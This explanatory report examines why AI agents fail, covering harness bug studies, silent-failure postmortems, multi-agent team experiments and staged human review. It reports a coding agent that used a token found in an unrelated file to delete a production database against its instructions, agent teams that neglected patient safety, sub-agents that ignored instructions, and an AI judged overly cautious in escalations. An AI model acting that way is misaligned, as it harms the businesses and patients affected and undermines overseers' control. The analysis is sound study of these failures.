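Some bugs appear only when a particular piece of harness code handles a particular model reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, found 255 of these among 3,037 actively discussed bug reports (8.4%) for Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In one, Codex copied the main agent's conversation to a sub-agent, along with a note that the next message was the sub-agent's own task. The sub-agent ignored the note, behaved as if it were the main agent and created more sub-agents, which did the same. This would not have happened if the model had followed the note, or if the harness had copied less of the conversation or limited the number of sub-agents.

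The Birmingham study put only 0.8% of its episodes in the mixed category, partly because it classified them by *primary* responsibility. People disagree about where that responsibility lies. Chen and colleagues report that users often proposed safeguards in the harness, while developers might blame the model or take a long time to respond.

An experiment can vary the model and the harness separately. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four harnesses with four models on up to six benchmarks and, with some extra configurations, analysed 52,168 runs. On 45 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36% and MiniMax M3 solved 31% in Codex CLI. In OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 32% and MiniMax M3 solved 63%. MiniMax M3 therefore failed many tasks in Codex CLI that it could probably have solved in OpenCode. Labelling these failures "model" or "harness" would hide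 that they depended on both.

The largest differences are hard to explain even with complete traces. On a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in Codex CLI, although every run in Codex CLI ended normally with a result the grader could read. Zhang and colleagues checked one possible cause: the model states in its reasoning that it will take an action but never requests it. This happened in 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs and in none of the OpenCode runs. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the missing actions explain very little of the 58-point gap.

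In *Agents' Last Exam*, by contrast, the model mattered more. Switching among 12 models moved the score by 16.8 points, while changing the harness moved it by 4.9 to 7.2. Both results can be right, because the effect of a harness varies widely. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of harness changed the score by 2.5 points for Qwen3.6 on a set of terminal tasks and by 74 points for MiniMax M3 on long-context tasks.

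The harness can affect how a failure is classified. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran the same two models in three harnesses. Goose tended to stop without committing to a solution, which counted as a reasoning failure. OpenHands more often ran out of turns. OpenCode ran out of time instead, partly because the test setup didn't limit its turns. Someone who collected only the OpenCode failures might conclude that the models were slow.

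### The argument from badly defined work

Another explanation is that agents fail for the same reasons as badly run teams: nobody has defined the task properly, information gets lost in handoffs, and nobody is responsible for checking the result. The main evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), which presents MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems developed from 150 traces. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories: specification issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

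*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 41.8% of the failures to specification, 36.9% to misalignment and 21.3% to verification. It describes MAST as a classification of faults made at design time, such as ambiguous prompts and badly specified roles. On that reading, more than 40% of the failures come from badly defined work.

The specification category contains more than bad specifications, so that reading goes too far. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which compares its own taxonomy with MAST, the category includes disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. An agent can disobey a clear instruction, which would be a fault of the model's judgement. Lost history may be a harness bug. Li, Bahsoon and Chen call the same category "specification and system-design failures", which shows how easily the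 same traces can be used to argue about either instructions or architecture.

The evidence on handoffs is more direct. The failures in MAST include agents failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. The agents in MAST's systems share a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* deals with agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Its taxonomy includes "delegation without integration", which occurs in both kinds of system, and "scope distortion", which is worse when agents can't see each other's information. For instance, the insurer's agent might ask a clinic's agent for the patient's whole treatment history, receive only this year's, and conclude that there was no earlier physiotherapy.

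Cemri and colleagues also report that better system design could improve results. Testing a design change is more persuasive than counting failures, because it changes the suspected cause and observes the result. But their analysis covers GPT-4 and Claude 3 on programming, mathematics and general tasks, and current models are much better at following instructions. There is even less evidence on ownership. The disputes that Chen and colleagues describe are about who should repair the software, not who was responsible for the agent's task.

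Bug collections contain a few clear cases of bad instructions. In SmolAgents, the manager agent's prompt gave the wrong name for the parameter used to delegate work ("request" instead of "task"), so delegation failed. Zhang, Zhang and Tan attribute eight of their 409 bugs (2%) to faulty prompts like this one. The figure covers only prompts inside the frameworks, not the instructions that companies write for their own agents.

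### The narrow and the broad claim

The counts support the claim that failures are often not architectural in the narrow sense. The categories closest to architectural failure account for 3.9% of bugs in one study and 2.8% in another, and even a generous count in the second reaches only about 17%. This evidence comes mostly from frameworks, and none of the collections is a random sample of failures in production, so the real share could differ. It may well be higher in systems with many agents, because dividing the work among agents makes it possible for one to ignore another's message. That design decision therefore contributes to MAST's misalignment failures, even when the model makes the immediate mistake.

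In the broad sense, the claim is hard to defend. All the framework bugs are in the system around the model because the researchers selected only such bugs, and outside conditions explain almost half of the Birmingham episodes. Designers could have prepared fallbacks for many of those conditions. The broad sense also has little practical use, since somebody could nearly always have added another check. One classification of this kind, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* attributes to Greyling (2026), sorts failures by the layer of the harness where a repair belongs. This helps engineers decide what to repair but can't show whether the harness caused the failure.

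### Which causes a test can reach

Faults in how agents are arranged are rare in these counts and fairly easy to test. In one SmolAgents bug, the manager agent answered before all the parallel subtasks had finished. A developer can test for this by making one mock agent reply late and checking that the manager waits. In the study by Zhang, Zhang and Tan, developers included a test with 66% of their fixes to the orchestration layer, compared with 47% for the layer that connects the framework to language models, where bugs were most common.

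Tests can also find many harness bugs, including the data format mismatches that top Shah and colleagues' list. Bugs that depend on an unexpected model reply are harder to find, because a mock returns only replies that a developer has thought of. Once a user has reported such a bug, the developer can save the reply and replay it, but must still decide what to check. In 108 of the 255 cases that Chen and colleagues collected, the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. In one of them, Codex condensed a long conversation and left out the edits it had already made, so the agent started again with a new plan. A test could confirm that the condensed version lists every edited file, but somebody would first have to realise that the list matters.

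External API and tool failures were the most common type of failure on GitHub, and a test run before release won't catch a change to the service a week later. Developers can simulate an outage to see whether the agent stops safely, and can run a small real request every hour to detect changes. A new model needs fresh evals in the insurer's own harness, because MiniMax M3's results show that a score from another harness may be of little use.

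Evals can test the model's judgement by estimating how often the agent is wrong on files with an agreed answer. They can also expose unclear instructions, if whoever wrote the answer key knew what the instructions were supposed to mean. But a rule that nobody at the insurer has thought of will be missing from the answer key too, so evals can't close the requirement gap.

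## Incident histories: failures that passed every automatic check

Counts across many projects show which kinds of failure are common, but bug reports rarely explain how a failure got past the tests. Explaining that requires a detailed history of one system. Since March 2026, the developer Wei Wu has run a personal assistant built on language models. By June, Wu had written postmortems (accounts of what went wrong and why) of 22 failures from an eight-week period. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as watching for new research papers, and sends the results to its user. It has 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which compare the system's written rules with its code and settings.

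Wu classes all 22 as silent failures, in which every automatic indicator still shows the system as healthy, although Wu also includes a few cases where an alert went out without instructions for responding. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (2026) describes one incident in which a new daily job went live but nobody added it to the computer's schedule. Because the job never started, it produced no error message for a monitor to detect. It missed two runs, and the user noticed after 48 hours.

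The total of 4,286 tests dates from near the end of the period. Wu counted 692 in early April, so some of the failures probably occurred when there were far fewer tests.

### How a bad character became a platform crisis

Every night, one job looks for connections among about 290 of the user's notes. A model first picks out the main points, then a model combines them into a report. One night the job failed as follows.

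1. Text that the system had copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The code that packaged the text for the model broke off at that character, so it sent an incomplete request.
3. The program that received the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The job printed this message on the channel where the next piece of code expected the model's main points, and that code saved the message as if it were one of them.
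5. The second model call received a collection of these error messages, with instructions to find common themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The model had turned a page of error messages into a readable report, a kind of failure Wu calls "fail-plausible". If an ordinary program had put the saved text straight into the digest, the user would have seen the error messages and known at once that something was wrong.

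Wu made four repairs, including cleaning up malformed characters and telling the model not to treat errors as news. The most important repair used three characters of code (`>&2`) to send error messages to a separate channel. A developer could have tested for this fault without a model, by making a request fail and checking that no error text appeared among the saved points. Nobody had written that test because nobody had imagined that the system could treat an error message as a finding.

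The insurer's workflow could fail in the same way. Suppose a clinic's records system returns "access denied" at step 7, and the harness saves that message with the patient's documents. The agent could then conclude that the documents contain no evidence of physiotherapy and refuse the scan. The refusal letter would pass the check at step 11 because every required field would be filled in.

### Five classes of silent failure

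Wu sorts the incidents by how they happened.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and platform | Code behaves differently on the live machine | The program that watches the other jobs stopped, and nobody noticed for seven days |
| Mistaken assumptions | One part expects something that another part doesn't always supply | A model left out one line of its reply, so every later item appeared under the wrong heading |
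| Swallowed or diluted errors | The system loses the error message, or the useful part of it | A digest failed for two days with the message "Bad Gateway", when the real cause was a used-up free quota |
| Fabrication | An error or stray text becomes a believable message | The Hugging Face report |
| Omissions and blind spots | Nobody carries out a step, or the diagnostic tool itself is faulty | The daily job that nobody added to the timetable |

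The last class is the largest, with eight incidents, and includes the failures that went undetected the longest. In one, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied scheduled programs access. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the right one. The search took so long partly because the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools. These tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

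Four of the incidents involved fabrication. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the same history as the user's conversation. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. Wu considers this class unique to systems with language models, but a simple script caused one of the four incidents. When a model call failed, the script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The result was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

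### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu found that nearly every incident had three parts: a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. In the Hugging Face case, the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the code that mixed error messages with data, and the concealer was the fluent report, which hid the result.

The distinction helps a developer decide what to repair. Removing the malformed character would have prevented that night's failure, but the next failed request could have produced another false report. The possible triggers are endless, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers, and its developers control them. Narrow repairs also don't prevent the same mistake elsewhere. Wu once corrected a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same fault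 into eight scripts. All eight then ran without the new check, because a safeguard let jobs continue when a check crashed.

This analysis counts against the claim that agent failures are often not architectural. Wu describes amplifiers as architectural flaws and argues that the failures arose from interactions between simple parts that were each correct. Forty jobs can form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and tests cover only the combinations that someone has thought of.

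The weight of this evidence again depends on what "architectural" means. Some incidents are architectural even in the narrow sense, such as the one in which the system stored alerts in the conversation history. Another began when the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that it used as a notepad but the surrounding software used as a control switch. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message with a code word that the software deleted, so the user received nothing. In both cases, two parts of the system shared storage that should have been separate.

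The Hugging Face failure is harder to classify. Its most important fix redirected one stream of text and left the parts unchanged, so most engineers would probably call it a coding error. The unscheduled job was a human oversight. Wu's incidents suggest that architectural faults in the narrow sense may matter more in a system of many connected jobs than the counts of framework bugs imply. But most of what Wu calls architecture fits only the broad sense of the word.

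### Who noticed, and how late

A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures. Typical clues were that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu spent 30 minutes each week looking at the product as a user would, with no coding allowed, and reports that he kept finding more silent failures this way than the automatic checks did.

The 70% is an estimate, and Wu acknowledges that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The person reading the messages had also built the system and knew what each one should contain. A patient who receives a well-written refusal from the insurer can't tell that the agent never opened the physiotherapist's notes. To catch that error, the insurer would need someone to read the refusal with the patient's file at hand.

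Unit tests discovered almost none of the 22 silent failures, but this is weak evidence about how useful the tests are. The collection leaves out any fault that a test caught before release, however many there were.

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, according to Wu's summary, although the postmortems also include a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. How long a failure went unnoticed depended less on how complicated the code was than on how far the fault was from anything anyone was observing. Ordinary coding errors were usually noticed at the next run, while faults in the operating system's permissions or in the monitoring itself could last for weeks. The true range may be wider, since the data doesn't include failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the period.

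Wu explains the gap by dividing checks into three depths. The shallowest confirms that something exists in the code or settings, the next that it works on the live machine, and the deepest that it achieves its purpose. In April, paper notifications failed for three days while all 692 tests passed. The scheduled jobs weren't loading the settings that contained the user's phone number, so they sent the messages to a placeholder number. The deepest check would have confirmed whether the messages arrived, which can require an answer from the user.

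### What the audit missed and what it later blocked

Partway through the period, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and checked whether the automatic audit, as it stood before each incident, could have caught it. This audit runs the governance checks on the system every day, and is not a process audit of finished runs.

| Question | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Could the earlier audit have fully prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
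| Could the earlier audit have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Did the audit miss it because no check covered that kind of problem? | 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block the same kind of failure, at least in part? | 13 of 15 |

Like the unit tests, the audit had little chance of scoring above zero, because a failure that it prevented wouldn't be on the list. The 12 are more informative, since they show that the audit mostly failed because whole subjects were missing from it. Running the existing checks more often would not have helped.

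Wu judged that the new checks would stop 13 (87%) of these failures, which suggests that people can often turn silent failures into automatic checks once they understand them. The period was too short to show how well the checks work over time. In a separate exercise, Wu simulated 16 kinds of damage, ten from known incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The system detected all 16, but only after Wu added more checks in response to the six new ones.

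Checks can also fail silently. Wu found that 67 of them had been running an empty piece of code, so they passed whatever the system did. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which still passed. Wu now tests every new check this way, applying the idea of mutation testing to live monitoring. Adding checks can itself cause failures. A program that compared the planned timetable with the real one and corrected any difference contributed to three incidents before Wu restricted it to reporting.

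Wu classified all of these incidents with Claude, an AI system that also helped develop the assistant and write the postmortems. Nobody classified them independently, so there is no measure of agreement. The postmortems and code are public, so others can check the details of a case. But the incidents all come from one system on one type of computer, and they can't establish how common each class is elsewhere.

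### A database deleted in nine seconds

Wu's user mostly suffered missing or misleading messages, but an agent with wider permissions can do serious damage before anyone reads its output. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gives another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

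The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token, a code that works like a password, in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and as far as PocketOS could see, its recent backups were gone too.

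The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began reconstructing reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Crane reports that the agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. But its token allowed deletion. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. Railway's software enforced only the token's permissions, so the written rule depended on the model obeying it.

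Crane asked the agent to explain, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. The model wrote it after the event, so although it may be accurate, it isn't good evidence of what led the agent to send the command.

Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as replying, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes evals for Railway's own chat assistant, but this command came from another company's agent and went directly to Railway's programming interface. An ordinary test of that interface wouldn't have helped either, because a test of a delete command passes when the volume disappears, as it did here. Krentsel and colleagues would call this a requirement gap.

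The two accounts differ on token permissions and backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make this choice clear when users created a token. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, even one limited to that environment might have been able to delete the live database, unless Railway also restricted what the token could do. Crane also writes that Railway kept the backups in the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says that Railway had further copies off site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

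### What an approval would have changed

Crane wants destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a message on another device. At PocketOS, this would have paused the run before any damage. The person asked to confirm would have seen a request to delete a volume during a task that didn't require deleting anything, and would have had good reason to refuse.

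The approval would have depended on what the request showed. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. If the request had shown nothing else, the person might have made the mistake the agent described and assumed the volume belonged to staging. A request labeled "production database, in use" would have been much harder to approve by accident. Neither account includes whether anyone had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it's unclear whether an approval step was missing or switched off.

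A delay could have limited the damage without requiring anyone's approval. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay to the API. A delay works better for databases than for the insurer's letters. Once a patient has read a refusal and cancelled a scan, correcting the decision can't restore the lost time, so a doctor's approval has to come before step 12.

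Tuszynski, in *Babysitter, Auditor, Prayer. Or Tests*, argues instead that PocketOS lost its database because no code checked whether the call was allowed. Tuszynski's remedy is a programmed test after every model output, which must pass before the next step can run. This is convincing for PocketOS, because a rule that blocks deletions during staging tasks doesn't need a person to judge each case and isn't subject to fatigue.

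But Tuszynski uses "test" broadly enough to include a rule that sends high-risk actions to a person for approval, and therefore disagrees with Crane less than the title suggests. These checks also run while the agent works, whereas developers run a test suite before release. They are most useful where someone can write down in advance what must be true, which nobody at the insurer can do for the "early March" file.

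In July 2025, before the similar loss at PocketOS, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases changes where information is kept and what can reach it, so it is an architectural repair even in the narrow sense. *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (SC Media UK) describes another deletion in 2026. At PocketOS, the agent's decision started the failure, but the token and the immediate deletion determined how much damage it did.

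### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case can refute a general claim. The Hugging Face report disproves the idea that a system must be healthy if all its checks pass. A case can also show how a failure happened in enough detail to suggest a fix. If a failure developed over six steps and someone can show that step 4 passed error text on as data, it is reasonable to conclude that keeping errors separate from data would have stopped the failure at that point.

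These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out the successes. Wu lists 22 failures but not the number of runs. If each of the 40 jobs ran once a day, there would have been about 2,240 runs in eight weeks, but some jobs ran more often, and a single fault could spoil every run for weeks. Nor has anybody counted how many times coding agents deleted the right volume in the month of the PocketOS incident. A company may publish an account of losing its database, but it has little reason to report that an engineer refused a bad request at the last moment.

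The people who wrote these accounts also have interests. Crane had contacted lawyers and wanted Railway and Cursor to change their products, Railway was recommending its own tools for agents, and Wu publishes the checking software as a package. Their facts may still be right, and Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the main sequence of events despite being on opposite sides. But none of them compared similar systems with and without human review. At PocketOS, an approval request would have gone to a person who might have read it carefully or might have just clicked "yes". To find out how often reviewers do each, researchers would have to give them a mix of good and bad requests and count the mistakes.

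## Staged human review: the analogy with human work, trials and pilots

Companies rely on approvals every day because employees, like agents, make mistakes. An O'Reilly article bases its case for managing agents on this fact. It argues that businesses survive with imperfect staff because they limit what each person can access, monitor the work and hold people accountable for it. The author's company builds tools for managing agents, and the article offers no measurements, so its argument is still a hypothesis.

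The senior colleague's sign-off on a new examiner's refusals is one such control. The colleague can judge the "early March" letter when it arrives, even if nobody has written down the right answer in advance.

Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) gives one reason why these habits might carry over. Developers take inspiration from people when designing models and train them with human feedback, so methods of managing people may also suit agents, even if agents have nothing like a human nature.

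### Where agents differ from employees

The insurer's examiners may disagree about the "early March" letter, but twenty copies of one agent with the same instructions will tend to make the same mistake on every such file, with no colleague to object. However, a single correction to the instructions reaches every copy, while the examiners would each need retraining.

Shared errors also make it less effective for one agent to review another's work. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty decisions, and their misses are independent, only 4% of the faulty decisions get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy that misses the same ones, 20% still get past. Most real pairs will fall between these two cases.

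Agents also produce more work than people can read. At ten minutes per file, checking the insurer's 1,000 weekly requests would take 167 hours, which is more than four people working full-time. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* says that agents can turn a 10-step process into a 50-step one and still make it more efficient, which leaves reviewers with many more steps to follow.

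Finally, agents don't face the consequences that push people to tell the truth. O'Reilly's article points out that this pressure grows as the consequences become more serious, from a bad performance review to prosecution. Somebody else therefore has to be responsible for an agent's work. TechTarget notes that a checkpoint can hold an action for review, but a person must still be accountable for the decision.

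### Organisational remedies inside a team of agents

Researchers can test whether management methods work on agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at respecting safety and ethics. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why and tried several remedies that a human manager would recognise.

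In their most detailed test, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version of the job went to a single agent. The other went to a project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 27 would cost at least:

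(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the experiment, the teams' programs scored about 59 percentage points lower than those of single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

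The order reversed when the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An insurer therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or even the same team on other work.

The remedies had very different effects on the sepsis task.

| Remedy | Effect on the gap |
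|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review by a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager | Did not close it |
| The same reviews, with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system | Did not close it |
| Making every coder responsible for overall safety | Did not close it |
| Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
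| A written statement of the safety requirements | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file | Effective with three models, uneven with two |
| A safety lead and a written statement together | Closed it reliably |

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents did. Each coder tended to finish its own module and leave the complete program to other agents. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency because other people are present.

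A regression supports this explanation. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only about 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. The written requirements seem to work differently, since they hardly changed those three behaviours but made the agents' decisions more cautious. The explanation is weaker on the news task, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The combined remedy also left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short of a single agent on that task.

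These results support only part of the analogy with an office. Peer review, which many managers would try first, helped little. Appointing one agent to look after the whole system worked much better. That agent faced no penalty for failing, so a clear assignment seems to help even without accountability in the human sense. The insurer could make one agent responsible for the entire decision and let it reopen the step 7 summary, instead of asking each agent to check its neighbour's output.

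But the experiment measured a choice between two goals, not the correction of mistakes. A program that treated every patient would score perfectly on safety and cost an enormous amount of money. The reviewers were agents running the same model as the coders, so the poor results of peer review don't show that human reviewers, or even a different model, would do as badly.

### What a person can approve

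Human reviewers can enter a workflow at several points, and each gives them something different to judge.

| What the person approves | Example at the insurer | What the review can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan | The records the agent intends to consult at step 7 | A poor approach, before the agent spends time on it | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| An action | A message asking the clinic for more documents | Harm from that action | A problem that builds up over many harmless-looking actions |
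| A finished stage | The summary of the file after step 7 | An error that later steps would build on | Anything that goes wrong later |
| A result | The refusal letter, just before step 12 | A wrong decision, before it reaches the patient | Evidence that the agent never opened, if the reviewer reads only the letter |

The insurer should put reviews where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Utah, which supervises trials of AI in medicine, uses a similar rule to decide what to allow. Its Office of AI Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use of AI the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm is to reverse.

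A team can compare possible checkpoints with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's work is wrong at a given checkpoint, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the mistake, *L* the loss that the correction avoids and *r* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if *p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose 3% of refusals are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of those, and each wrong refusal costs $2,000 in delays and appeals. Reviewing a refusal then saves $48 on average, which justifies $30 of a doctor's time. If an unnecessary request for documents costs $20, reviewing a request at the same error and catch rates saves only 48 cents, so the insurer should let the agent send it without review. Estimating *L* is the hard part, because the worst consequence of a wrong refusal is that a patient goes without care.

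Some companies are moving away from approving individual steps. TechTarget describes a shift at the software company SAP from a "human in the loop", who must approve work before it continues, to a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. This takes less time per case but no longer guarantees that someone has looked at the work before it goes out.

### One review or three?

Several reviews along the way are not necessarily better than one at the end. Suppose a workflow has 12 independent steps, each with a 97% chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the result. Without any review, 0.97^12, or 69%, of results are correct. A final reviewer who catches and repairs 80% of the faulty results raises this to 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 94%.

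Now suppose the insurer reviews the work after every four steps instead. Each group of four steps is correct with probability 0.97^4, or 88.5%. A reviewer who catches 80% of faulty groups leaves 2.3% of all groups faulty, so all three groups are correct about 93% of the time (0.977^3). Three reviews do slightly worse than one because some runs contain mistakes in more than one group. In this calculation, a final reviewer who notices that something is wrong can repair the whole result, whereas staged reviewers have to catch the fault in each group separately.

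Small changes in the catch rate matter more than the number of reviews.

| Reviews | Faulty work caught at each review | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 69% |
| One at the end | 80% | 94% |
| Three | 70% | 90% |
| Three | 80% | 93% |
| Three | 90% | 97% |

Three reviews do as well as the single review if each catches about 82% of faulty groups. That rate should be easy to reach if smaller pieces are simpler to check. Comparing the summary of a clinic's file with the file is probably easier than working backwards from a persuasive refusal letter. But if tripling the number of reviews leaves reviewers tired or rushed, the catch rate could easily fall to 70%, and the insurer would pay for more reviews and get worse results.

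Staging can also reduce rework. If step 2 goes wrong and only the final reviewer notices, the workflow may have to repeat 11 steps. Catching the error in a review after step 4 would limit that to three. The arithmetic also holds only if the final reviewer can repair everything, which isn't true if the agent has already done something irreversible.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 80% in this example is an assumption. Pan and colleagues found that human evaluation is common among teams with agents in production, but that doesn't show how accurate the reviewers are.

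Evidence from human work is mixed. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal method of software inspection in which members of a small group prepare separately, go through a program together, record the faults and later check the repairs. On one project, inspections caught 82% of the errors found during development. These reviewers had time to prepare and a procedure to follow, unlike someone clicking through approval requests.

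Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. In a 2020 systematic review, Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors more than single-checking. One possible reason is that the checks aren't always independent. A nurse who hears a colleague's calculation before repeating it may confirm the same mistake. A doctor at the insurer who reads the agent's reasons before opening the file runs the same risk.

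Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors as agents improve and errors become rarer. In laboratory experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Reading medical files is a different task, but a doctor who catches 80% of the errors in a batch with many may catch a smaller share when 99 files in 100 are fine.

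With agents, the same concern is called approval fatigue, in which people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, and developers now let software approve some routine actions. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since attentive users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless.

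Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 set of user studies, tested a new display of the steps an agent takes when operating a computer. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their judgements, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An insurer that measured only reviewing time and staff satisfaction would think the display was a success.

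### Doctors who checked an AI's prescriptions

Since late 2025, the company Doctronic has used AI to process prescription renewals in a Utah pilot, under an agreement that suspends some of the state's rules. In the first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the reviewer asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought so raised the figure to 97%.

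The rise from 91% to 97% is weaker evidence than it looks, because second physicians examined only the cases that the first had questioned, so the agreement figure could go up but not down. They might have questioned some approved renewals if they had examined any. The sample was also small, and the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since started an independent review.

Physicians also judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of its clinical escalations, the cases it passed to a person instead of recommending renewal. Unnecessary escalations are safer than wrong renewals, but they still take up physicians' time. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, which would reduce the workload but might also let through more mistakes.

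According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but it means a disagreement between the AI and a reviewer doesn't show which of them was wrong. By spring 2026 the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, though it also had no robust evidence on the benefits. Every renewal still needed a physician's authorisation at that point, so the safety record reflects the physicians' work as well as the AI's.

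The state later changed the rule for moving to lighter review. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medications. The change is sensible, since 250 successful renewals of blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence that Doctronic handles antidepressants well. The insurer would face the same problem if it reduced reviews of surgery because the agent had done well on back scans.

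### Utah's acne pilot

A newer pilot lets an AI start a treatment. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for mild to moderate acne in Utah without a doctor's visit. Its app examines photographs of the patient's face and a medical history, then chooses from eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The patient numbers for each stage come from HealthDay, and the details of the review come from the state's account.

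| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The AI sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review them all weekly |
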